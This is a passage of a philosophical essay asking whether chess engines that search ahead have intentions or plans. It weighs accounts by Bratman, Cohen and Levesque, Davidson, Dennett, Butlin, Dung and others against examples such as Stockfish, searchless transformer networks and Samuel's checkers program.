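An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

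(INTEND₁ x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))

A question mark means that the condition before it holds at that moment, and a semicolon means "followed by". So x has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that a was about to happen. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If a woman intends to delete a file and her elbow hits the key, she has not achieved the goal in this definition, even though the file is gone. The definition may be too strict for some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it has fulfilled his intention, though not by acting intentionally.

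People also intend outcomes without knowing exactly how they will bring them about. For these cases the definition is longer, so B and C stand here for two of its parts:

(INTEND₂ x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x (B ∧ C)?; e; p?))

Here ∃ means "there is some", and e and e′ are sequences of events. The agent has the persistent goal of having brought about p by doing some e. Just beforehand, two conditions must have held:

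- B, which is (BEL x ∃e′ (HAPPENS x e′; p?)): x believed that there was something she could do, e′, that would bring about p.
- C, which is ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?)): it was compatible with x's goals that e would do so.

Since e and e′ can differ, the agent doesn't need to foresee every step.

A persistent goal, as defined so far, is more rigid than Bratman's intentions in one way, since the agent can't give it up just because something better has come along. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent "fanatically" committed and add an escape condition, q, which stands for the agent's reason for keeping the goal. If the man is flying home only to see his wife, he can drop the goal when he learns that she will be away. The definition is looser than Bratman's account in another way, since it restricts when an agent gives up a goal but not how often she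 reconsiders it. An agent who reconsidered everything each minute would still have a persistent goal if she always reached the same conclusion.

Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that the logic also has some odd consequences. Creel and colleagues explain that under the original definition an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires her to believe that she has not just done the action, and after the first time she knows that she has. They solve this by tying each action to an expected result, so a lumberjack who swings his axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. Singh also found that under certain assumptions the agent's goal is bound to come about even if she does nothing to achieve it. Creel and colleagues block this by adding the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

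### Acting for a reason

Other philosophers think having an intention requires less planning. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) as first of all an account of doing something on purpose. Anscombe ties intentional action to the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for the agent's own reason. The question applies to a man working a pump whether he answers that he is filling a cistern or that he is doing it for no particular reason. Anscombe also doesn't need a separate mental state for future intentions. Someone buying eggs could answer either "I'm making a cake" or "I'm going to make a cake", and Anscombe sees no sharp difference between these answers.

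Her account is demanding in a different respect, because she thinks people who act intentionally have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, summarises her example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and lists what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match a list, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopper's list.

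Donald Davidson's 1963 account is simpler. An action is intentional if the agent has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, believes that this action is of that kind, and acts because of both. The man who raises his arm for a cab meets these conditions without any earlier plan. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way, which is hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who means to shake as a signal to a confederate, but is made so nervous by the thought that he shakes unintentionally.

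Davidson later accepted that his account left out intentions formed before any action, such as intending to write a book review before opening the book. In 1978 he proposed that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two equally good options, and so intend one without judging it better. If intending an option only required judging it no worse than the others, a person could make that judgement about both options and would then intend both, even if she knew she could do only one.

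### Building intentions from beliefs and desires

Some philosophers accept that people have intentions for the future but deny that these are a kind of mental state distinct from beliefs and desires. David Velleman holds that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do. He argues that people want to understand their own behaviour, which gives them a motive to do what they expect themselves to do. Michael Ridge explains intentions mainly in terms of desires. He includes a desire not to deliberate further unless relevant new information turns up, which is meant to explain why intentions resist reconsideration.

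Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, thinks this addition is a mistake. Desires direct attention, so someone with Ridge's extra desire would keep watching herself for signs of deliberation, and most people who have made up their minds don't do this. In his own account, a person intends an outcome if three conditions hold. First, she desires the outcome. Second, she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that a certain action in that situation would make the outcome more likely. Third, if she came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would make her start the action without further practical reasoning.

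A case in Bratman's book seems to count against such views. He imagines that he most wants to go to the Tanner library at noon but is still thinking about taking the afternoon off for a concert, so his strongest desire has not settled what he will do. Sinhababu can reply that strength of desire was never enough on his account, and that if Bratman would still have to think at noon, he fails the third condition. Sinhababu also thinks there is little need to explain why people don't keep reopening their decisions, since they don't keep reopening their beliefs either. On his account, people avoid conflicting plans because they believe they will do what they intend. Someone who believes he will be in the library at noon won't seriously plan to be somewhere else then.

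Sinhababu also tries to explain why some intentions are less stable than others. Susie intends to leave Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay, and she changes her mind without having learned anything new. This seems a plausible account of how intentions strengthen and weaken. It does not show when it would be reasonable for her to reconsider, which Bratman also tries to explain, but Sinhababu says he is not giving an account of rational action. He also limits his claim to humans, and accepts that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions were not made up of beliefs and desires.

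Logicians also disagree about whether intention reduces to other mental states. Cohen and Levesque construct it from beliefs and goals, while Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* treats it as a basic state alongside belief and desire. Cariani thinks the question matters little to someone building an agent, because even if intentions consist of beliefs and desires, a designer has good reason to treat them separately if they have a distinct function.

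### How ordinary speakers draw the line

In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2001) studied the everyday concept of intention. They propose that people use three clues to tell an intention from a desire. An intention is about the person's own action, results from reasoning, and comes with commitment.

They tested the clue about content on nearly 400 sentences from a news database. When the verb was "intend", "plan" or "decide", what followed referred to the agent in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also gave groups of 109 and 206 college students sentences with a missing verb and asked them to pick the best verb from a list. The table shows how often students chose "intend", "plan" or "decide" over verbs such as "want" and "hope".

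| Missing verb describes someone's attitude to… | Chose an intention verb |
|---|---|
| Being back by midnight herself ("I am serious") | 82% |
| Someone else being back by midnight ("I am serious") | 6% |
| Buying risky stock, as her answer to an urgent need for money | 89% |
| Buying risky stock, while afraid of losing a lot of money | 30% |
| Moving to Europe, having already given notice | 84% |
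| Moving to Europe next year | 41% |
| Moving to Europe some day, as a childhood dream | 15% |

Commitment made a large difference in the sentences about Europe, where the action stayed the same. Malle and Knobe suggest that people look for several signs of commitment, such as spending money in advance, giving up alternatives, and announcing a decision so that backing out would be embarrassing. But the sentences also differed in other ways, and people would naturally "hope" to fulfil a childhood dream whatever they had decided. The study was also about which words people choose, and Malle and Knobe leave open what intentions are. Still, the results suggest that Bratman's emphasis on commitment is close to ordinary usage.

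### What each account asks of a searching program

On Davidson's early account and Sinhababu's, a program that has beliefs and desires needs little more to have intentions. The hard question is whether it has beliefs and desires at all. A program that makes a move because it has computed a high score for it looks a little like someone acting on a desire and a belief. Sinhababu measures motivation by multiplying the strength of a desire by how much an action would raise the chance of satisfying it, and a program that weights scores by probabilities does a similar calculation.

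Cohen and Levesque's definition is also fairly easy to apply if something in the program counts as a belief and something else as a goal. One can then check whether the program treats an outcome as not yet achieved and when it stops pursuing that outcome. Whether the program meets the definition may depend on the outcome chosen, since a program could pursue a win for a whole game while changing its intended moves every turn. Because the definition allows constant rethinking, a program might satisfy it by starting again each turn and arriving at the same goal.

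That would not be enough for Bratman. An earlier decision has to affect later thinking, by raising the question of how to carry it out and by excluding some options before the agent compares them. It also has to survive some changes that would have led the agent to choose differently if it were deciding from scratch. These conditions are harder for a program to meet, but they are specific enough to test. A program that failed them might still act intentionally, since Bratman allows that people do some things spontaneously.

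Anscombe's and Velleman's accounts are difficult for another reason: they require an agent to have some understanding of what it is doing. A chess engine's principal variation includes the moves it currently predicts it will make. But on Anscombe's account, it matters whether the engine uses that line to guide its moves, as the shopper uses his list, or only corrects the line afterwards to match them, as the detective corrects his record.

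## The case that forward search is enough

Anyone who thinks forward search is enough for planning agency has to show that a program that works out a line of moves has also, in some sense, settled on it. The least demanding argument for this depends only on the best way to predict what the program will do, not on how the program works.

### Predicting a chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. She could in principle work it out from the machine's physics or its program, but either would take far too long, and he thought the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. Her best hope is to work out the most rational move, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make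 it. He calls this the intentional stance. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states to it.

To reach planning agency, the argument must also assume that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it works well enough. Dennett did not assert this in 1971. His definition doesn't require an intentional system really to have beliefs and desires, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether one called its states beliefs or "belief-analogues". In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung adopts a firmer version that he finds in Dennett's later work. On this version, having a goal in the minimal sense consists in an objective pattern of behaviour that the intentional stance reveals. A chess engine then has goals, but a pocket calculator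 doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any outcome.

Critics can object that a useful way of talking about a program need not describe anything inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recounts an example from Dennett's 1977 review of a book by Jerry Fodor. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps an opponent, who can expect to chase that queen around the board, but nothing stored in the program means anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor held that a belief can cause behaviour only through an explicit representation of what is believed, so the example seems to count against his view. His view can be defended on the grounds that a program has to represent what it consults, such as positions on the board, but need not represent rules that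 it merely conforms to, and this program never consults a rule about queens.

Fodor's distinction favours search programs in one respect, because a program that looks ahead consults its own possible future moves and lists some of them in its principal variation. But a newspaper columnist who works out ten moves for White also has an explicit line, without intending to play any of it.

A more serious problem is that the argument from prediction works just as well for programs that don't search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to play chess without explicit search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates from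 the position and the move. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The table compares the network with other programs. The tournament ratings come from games among the programs, so they aren't comparable with ratings against people. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct.

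| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No tree search | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | No tree search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

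Search makes programs stronger, but an opponent should still predict the searchless network's moves as she predicts Stockfish's, by working out the best move and expecting it. If success at prediction shows that Stockfish has plans, it shows that the network has them too. This is awkward because the network receives only the current position and a few counters. It has no record of what it was doing a move ago, and Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround to stop it from drifting into draws by repetition.

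A defender of search can correctly reply that the network owes its skill to Stockfish's searches, which supplied all its training targets. Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. But the argument from prediction was about what the program does now. Someone who adds that the program, or its teacher, must have searched at some point is no longer relying on prediction alone.

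Later work has not restored a special role for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks built to play well rather than to imitate a search program. One of them recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, and found the only move that drew. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless network, trained on Stockfish 17's output, that can produce a move for any arrangement of the pieces.

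A network that plays without explicit search may still do something like search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network running without its tree search. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on squares involved in future moves also impaired the network's choice of its current move unusually badly. In 2025 Diogo Cruz found signs that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions. These findings may not carry over to the newer networks Leela's developers have since trained. Still, they suggest that "without search" can only mean without a search that a programmer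 wrote. They don't rescue the argument from prediction, since the opponent's method works whether or not she knows about them.

Even where the intentional stance predicts a chess engine's moves perfectly, it may not justify attributing intentions to the engine. An opponent can work out the engine's best move from the present position, using its goals, its information and the rules, so she doesn't need to suppose that it decided anything on an earlier turn. Attributing an intention to it would improve her predictions only if the engine sometimes stuck to an earlier line when a fresh calculation favoured another. Dennett's argument makes a fair case for attributing something like beliefs and desires to the engine, but it doesn't require attributing plans.

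### Acting on what a search finds

A case for search in particular has to start with the difference between what Stockfish and a searchless network compute before moving. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment for forward search can act for reasons, in what he considers a reasonable sense of the phrase. The four steps below set out his argument, drawing partly on Dung's quotations.

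1. The system represents which states its actions would lead to and how valuable those states are.
2. Given the system's goals, these facts count in favour of some actions over others.
3. The system chooses its action on the basis of these facts.
4. A system that chooses on the basis of facts that count in favour of its action acts for a reason.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in animals. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. A rat that presses from habit keeps pressing, but if the rat presses less at the next opportunity, before it could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, its pressing depended on how much it valued the food.

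Chess programs would differ in the same way if the rules changed so that stalemate, now a draw, became a win for the side that forced it. A basic Monte Carlo program would need only a new way of scoring finished games, and its next search would start to favour moves that lead to stalemate. The network of Ruoss and colleagues would keep predicting Stockfish's old estimates until somebody retrained it. AlphaZero would fall in between, because its search would score a stalemate correctly when it reached one, but its network would still value earlier positions by the old rule. Search therefore affects how a program responds to its goals, which supports the first three steps. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency, in nature and in machines.

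Dung rejects the fourth step. He agrees that choosing by the value of expected outcomes is important, but he calls it goal-directed control and counts it as a high degree of goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is one of five dimensions on which agents can differ, and acting for reasons belongs to another. The right-hand column of the table shows how his criteria apply to AlphaZero.

| Dimension | What it covers | AlphaZero |
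|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some outcomes reliably; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of what they lead to | High |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at a high level, relying on learning over built-in knowledge | Mixed: it learned from its own games but needs someone to start one |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person to carry out its output | Low: it acts only within a game |
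| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period | Some |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | None, unless it has beliefs and can reflect on them |

Dung thinks Monte Carlo tree search is enough to show that a program has some planning ability. He also follows Butlin in requiring that a system learn which steps are useful, instead of having them all built in. But his definition of planning, which he takes from other researchers, covers making predictions over many steps "and/or" making decisions that depend on one another, and these are rather different abilities. A chess engine certainly makes predictions over many moves. It is less clear that its decisions depend on one another, since it can choose each move without using its last decision. A traveller's decisions do depend on one another, because buying the train ticket makes sense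 only given her decision to go. An engine could therefore score well on the planning dimension without having adopted a plan.

Dung objects to the fourth step on the grounds that something can calculate the outcomes of possible actions without anyone acting for a reason. When a person reaches for a cup, parts of her brain may predict the results of possible arm movements and select a movement. She can't reflect on these calculations and may not be aware of them. If calculating outcomes were enough, the calculations would count as her reasons for moving her elbow in a particular way. Dung therefore requires that a system have beliefs of its own and be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them.

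Dung's test for belief, borrowed from Newen and Starzak, has three parts. The system needs information that it can combine with different goals. That information needs some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and their properties. The system must also sort and correct its information in response to new evidence. STRIPS does quite well on the first two. Its statement that box 1 is at location b names an object and a place, and the program can use it for any goal a user enters. It does badly on the third, because only its own operators change its description of the world while it plans. Dung thinks some present or near-future systems that learn with a model might pass the whole test, though they would still have to reflect on their reasons.

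The demand for reflection is open to dispute. A dog that goes round a fence to reach a ball seems to have a reason for its detour, whether or not it can think about its reasons. Dung claims only that beliefs and reflection together are sufficient for acting for reasons, and he leaves open whether a simpler creature could do so in another way. Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms, so he can accept that people have a more demanding one. Some of the disagreement is about which form should be called agency. The example of the arm is harder for Butlin to answer, because it suggests that the calculation has to belong to the agent in a way that forward search alone does not guarantee.

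If Butlin is right anyway, an engine that plays a bishop move because its search found that the move wins a rook acts for a reason, much as the man hailing a cab does. Acting for a reason might be nearly enough for an intention on Davidson's early account or Sinhababu's, but it would not give the engine a plan in Bratman's sense.

### Planning as simulation

The 2026 abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* tries to close this gap by changing the account of human planning. To find out how good a trip to New York would be, a traveller has to simulate it, including some way of getting there. Four hours on a crowded coach might make the trip worse than staying at home. One calculation selects both the end and the means, because the value of the end depends on the means.

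She doesn't need to simulate every muscle movement to do this. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "options" for bundles of small actions that an agent can treat as a single step, such as taking a train.

Research on human planning gives this picture a good deal of support. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that cognitive scientists mostly model human planning as the search of a decision tree. They define planning as simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one with the highest expected value, which is close to the abstract's definition. In one line of work, people played a game where the aim is to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. The best model of their moves scores positions by simple patterns, extends the most promising line, and drops branches that look bad.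 It also includes random noise and occasional oversights, which make it err as people do. When fitted to individual players, the model indicates that experts look further ahead than novices.

The evidence is limited even on how people make plans. In the standard two-stage choice experiment, people behave as though they combine simulation with simple habits, but researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. Some argue that elaborate habit learning could produce the behaviour others attribute to simulation. People may also store long-range predictions of where their actions tend to lead, which would let them respond to some changes without simulating each step. Kuperwajs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess, where the comparison with engines would be most direct.

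The studies also suggest that people often simplify a problem before they search, by breaking it into smaller ones and working on a version that leaves out most of the details. This is compatible with the abstract, since the simplified version can be simulated too, but it also resembles Bratman's partial plans. Someone who decides between going to New York and staying home on a rough guess about the journey, and leaves the choice of train until Thursday, has settled on an end before the means. The abstract may be right that she could not have ignored means entirely, but it doesn't follow that she chose one.

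The main weakness of the thesis is that a plan outlasts the simulation that produced it. In brain recordings, the slower kind of simulation takes about 800 milliseconds per step, and the faster kind takes between 40 and 200. The traveller's plan lasts from Monday to Saturday, and for most of that time she is working, sleeping or feeding her cat and simulates nothing to do with New York. If planning is simulation, then she planned for only a minute or so on Monday, and something else must explain why she still has a plan on Wednesday.

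A defender could say that she has stored the result. People do seem to run some simulations during rest and use the results later, but models of this process usually store only an improved estimate of how good each choice is. With such an estimate, she would judge on Wednesday that New York looks better than staying at home, but she would not have decided to go. The "options" used in reinforcement learning come closer to a decision, because an agent that has started one normally follows it until a stopping condition ends it. But the stopping condition is an addition to the simulation, so the thesis would need a second part about when agents stay with what they have chosen.

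One experiment in the review suggests what that part might look like. People watched a lattice of discs scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path with the largest discs, which were worth the most. When the task became demanding, they looked less far ahead or recalculated less often, rather than making each calculation less precise. Recalculating less often means following an existing path for a while, which is at least a small case of holding a plan. This fits Bratman's point that thinking takes time. But the path lasted only seconds and nobody else was relying on it, so experiments on how people persist with goals are more directly relevant.

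### Intent in a causal model

Computer scientists have also tried to define intention in a way that lets us test programs for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Now suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

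The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Some variables stand for the agent's decision, some for outcomes, and some for utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, and let π′ be an alternative policy. The agent intends the outcomes Y only if, for some π′,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

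where E[U] is expected utility. Y must also contain nothing superfluous, so no smaller set of outcomes may pass the same test. This matters when someone acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. The three together are intended, but the newsletter she starts to receive is not, because the test works without it. The full definition also takes chance into account, so that an agent does not intend an outcome in situations where it would have happened regardless.

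A queen sacrifice in chess illustrates this. Suppose White can take a pawn next to Black's king with the queen, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with the king, which puts the king on an open file, where a rook gives checkmate. White could instead play a quiet move with a 70% chance of winning. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, the sacrifice is worth 1 and the quiet move 0.7. The test measures how good the quiet move would be if it were certain to have one of the sacrifice's effects. If that effect is losing the queen, the quiet move's value falls to White's chance of winning without a queen, assumed here to be 0.1.

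| Effect added to the quiet move | Value of the quiet move | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Black is checkmated | 1 | Yes |
| Black's king is on the open file | 1, because the rook can then give mate | Yes, as a means |
| White has lost the queen | 0.1 | No |

A chess player would probably agree. White gives up the queen to draw the king out and give mate, and accepts its loss as an unwanted side effect. But the verdict depends on treating the king's new square and the loss of the queen as separate outcomes, even though one capture causes both. If a single variable represented the capture, the test would count both as intended.

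The definition can also handle mistakes, because the model is meant to contain what the agent takes to be true. In Berliner's example of the horizon effect, a program pushes a useless pawn and scores the position as if its bishop were safe. Relative to its own search, the program pushes the pawn with the intention of saving the bishop, even though in the actual game the bishop is lost whatever it does.

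Ward and colleagues add a second definition for cases where nobody can inspect the agent's model or its goals. An observer fixes an outcome in the environment and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this definition to two programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During the first program's training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. The second program had trained with coins in many places, and it changed course to collect the coin.

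The two definitions agree only if the agent always takes the best available action and would switch policies only if the new one were strictly better. A chess engine may not meet the second condition. If White were certain to win whatever it played, all its moves would be worth 1, and the engine might still sacrifice its queen because it examined that move first. The observer would see no change in behavior and wrongly conclude that the engine had not sacrificed its queen in order to win.

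Neither definition requires search. A program that reacts to each situation with a learned response can meet the behavioural one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends a related view about programs that do no planning, comparing them with fast, automatic thinking in people. A searching program has an advantage under the first definition, because an observer can read its expectations from the search tree instead of guessing them.

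So a chess engine can literally intend to give mate, in the sense that Ward and colleagues define. But they explicitly distinguish this from an intention for the future, and their mathematics covers only a single decision. The sacrifice and the rook's move are two decisions, so applying the definition to both means treating White as choosing a whole policy at the start, which is to take the pawn and then give mate with the rook. The rook's move then counts as an intended outcome of the sacrifice. This doesn't establish an intention about the next turn, because the definition would give the same result for an engine that erased its memory after taking the pawn and found the mate again from scratch as for a player who had decided on both moves and was now carrying out the second.

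## Whether a searching program commits to anything

A player who has decided on a two-move combination and an engine that finds the second move from scratch may play the same game. If anything separates them, it is commitment. In Bratman's shortest list of what intentions do, which Sinhababu quotes, they control conduct, have inertia, and serve as inputs to further reasoning. A chess engine's workings are open enough to check for all three.

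### One role at a time

Suppose Stockfish is playing White and displays a ten-ply line in which a rook reaches the seventh rank. It plays the line's first move, and Black makes the predicted reply.

The search controlled the move that the engine has just made, but White's four remaining moves in the line don't control its later play, because a new search will choose the next move without using the line on the screen. If someone edited that line so that White's next move was a blunder, the engine would play as well as ever. By contrast, a traveller might miss her show if someone changed its day in her diary from Saturday to Sunday.

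Engines that keep searching during the opponent's turn are a partial exception. Many engines can do this, and they usually assume the reply they predicted, so part of the old line does shape the later search. But that part is only a prediction of Black's move. If Black plays something else, the engine searches from the actual position instead, and it hasn't settled what White will do in either case.

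An intention also creates new problems to solve. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to reach the airport. Every Stockfish search looks for the best move, whatever the last search found. If the program had decided to bring its rook to the seventh rank, its next search would look for a way to get the rook there. STRIPS comes closer to this, because once it has selected the push of box 2, it has to find a way to get the robot to location c. But this happens within a single run, and the program can drop the push as soon as another branch looks more promising.

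Intentions also rule options out. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), an unsigned conference abstract, points out that an option conflicting with a standing intention tends to drop out before the agent works out its value. A filter based only on value could not do this, since the agent might value the excluded option highly. Chess engines filter by value. Alpha-beta skips moves that cannot improve the result, and Leela's network steers the search away from moves that look weak. Neither excludes a strong move because it would interfere with a planned rook manoeuvre.

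The remaining question is whether a program's earlier choice of line has inertia. Engines do keep results from one search to the next, a practice that goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program saved positions it had met in play, each with a score from an earlier search. If a three-ply search ended at a saved position whose score came from another three-ply search, the program in effect searched six plies ahead. Saved results don't protect the old line, because a deeper search is, if anything, more likely to find what was wrong with it.

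Because Stockfish tries its stored move first, last turn's choice has a small advantage, which disappears if the search goes deep enough.

The reused search tree is the best candidate for inertia. A passage from the AlphaGo Zero paper, quoted in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess*, explains that the program chooses moves according to their visit counts, the number of simulations that have gone through each one. The reused tree keeps the old counts. Suppose 500 simulations carry over, 350 through move A and 150 through move B, and the program then runs 1,600 more, 720 through A and 880 through B. The totals are 1,070 for A and 1,030 for B. If the program plays the move with the higher count, it plays A, although the new simulations alone would have favoured B.

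Strictly speaking, this meets one of Bratman's conditions, since an earlier preference has survived a change that would have led a fresh search to a different choice. But the inertia is weak, like that of a well-supported opinion, which new evidence takes a while to shift. The old simulations are evidence about which move is better, and a program that pools all its evidence may be right to prefer A. The selection rule also works against the carry-over by giving a bonus to whichever move the search has tried less. Reuse is also optional in the library *mctx-az*, which includes a function for clearing the tree. Clearing it makes the program repeat some work, but it doesn't break a commitment.

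### The mate that never comes

An engine can still pursue something steadily for many turns, but the cause is easy to mistake. Suppose White can give checkmate immediately, but can also make a harmless king move that leaves the mate available next turn whatever Black does. A program that scores every forced win as 1 scores both moves 1. If it breaks ties by taking the first move on its list, and the king move comes first, it moves the king. On the next turn it faces the same tie and may do the same again, so it can keep displaying lines that end in mate without ever giving mate.

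The program would not put off checkmate forever, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Once its search reached that draw, the program would score further waiting as 0 and deliver checkmate at almost the last opportunity.

Samuel ran into this problem in checkers. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so a program that has stored all these positions as wins sees a win down every path and has no reason to take the short one. His remedy was to reduce the size of a score slightly for each ply between the present position and the result. With a reduction of 0.01 per ply, White's options look like this:

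| White's choice | Plies to mate | Score if every win counts as 1 | Score with 0.01 off per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate now | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Wait one move, then mate | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Wait two moves, then mate | 5 | 1 | 0.95 |

The program now gives mate at once. When it is losing, the same adjustment makes it choose the longest defence. Samuel called this a "sense of direction" and reported that several early attempts at learning failed because the program lacked a proper one.

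Scoring alone also makes the program pursue a longer mate steadily. A forced mate in five moves takes nine plies and scores 0.91. After White's first move and Black's reply, seven plies remain and the score is 0.93, while any slower route scores less. The program would play the same five moves if someone erased its memory after each turn, though a spectator would naturally think it had made a plan and was carrying it out. If Black blundered into a quicker and quite different mate, the program would switch to it, with no earlier plan to abandon.

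Programs that learn only from wins, draws and losses get no extra reward for winning quickly. Leela also estimates how many plies are left in a game, which it can use to tell a quick win from a slow one. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) lists this estimate among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked.

### The goal it cannot drop

The engine tries to win from the first move to the last. This might well count as a persistent goal under Cohen and Levesque's definition, which says that an agent keeps such a goal until she believes either that she has achieved it or that she never will. Samuel's program even meets the second condition in a loose sense, since it concedes when it calculates that it will lose.

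A goal can persist because the agent holds on to it, or because nothing the agent does could remove it. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026) that the goals of agents built on reinforcement learning persist for the second reason. Such an agent has a reward function, a rule that fixes how much each outcome is worth to it. Learning can change which actions the agent values, but not the rule itself. If the rule favours cheese over grapes, the agent may end up with grapes through ignorance or by accident, but it cannot choose them knowingly and competently. A chess engine likewise seems unable to learn to prefer losing.

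The traveller could drop her trip to New York. Her favourite singer is performing at home on Saturday and she would love to go, but she stays on the train because she has already decided to make the trip. Her commitment matters because she has a competing desire. Nothing competes with an engine's goal of winning, so the persistence of that goal is not evidence of commitment. The engine could keep or drop its plans for winning, but it reopens them on every turn.

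### Do people carry out projects differently?

The contrast with the traveller depends on people holding on to their plans. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), another conference abstract, describes a dispute about whether they do, using the example of someone who spends half a day assembling a complicated piece of furniture. On the proximal account, which the abstract attributes to a 2025 paper by Sripada, she only ever decides what to do next, and she keeps choosing to continue because the rewards stay much the same from one moment to the next. On Bratman's distal account, she decided in the morning to build the furniture, and that decision persists and controls what she does, sometimes despite a temptation to do something else.

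A program approaching mate under Samuel's scoring is a pure case of proximal agency. It would help a defender of search if Sripada is right that the proximal account is true of people too, because the traveller's trip would then have the same structure, and the program would lack nothing important that she has.

The abstract tests the two accounts on someone who must do a laborious task by Friday. She can put it off on any earlier day, but each delay increases the risk that something will prevent her from doing it at all. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the finished task is worth 20 to her, and the effort counts as 10 when it lies in the future but 13 when she has to make it now. On Monday, doing the task is worth 20 − 13 = 7. If each day's delay carries a 5% risk, leaving it until Tuesday is worth 0.95 × (20 − 10) = 9.5, so she leaves it. The same reasoning applies on Tuesday,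 Wednesday and Thursday, so she keeps waiting, like the engine that keeps delaying an available mate. She does the task on Friday if nothing has prevented it by then, which has a probability of about 81%.

Yet people often manage to do such things early in the week. The abstract considers three explanations from reinforcement learning and rejects them all:

- People who act on Monday show by doing so that the task was not really costly for them. This explanation makes temptation disappear by definition.
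- People take the mounting risk into account and adopt a policy of acting early. This works if the risk is high enough. At 40% a day, waiting until Tuesday is worth only 6, so acting on Monday wins, much as Samuel's deduction made the program give mate.
- People simulate the early action in advance and store it as part of a longer chunk of behaviour.

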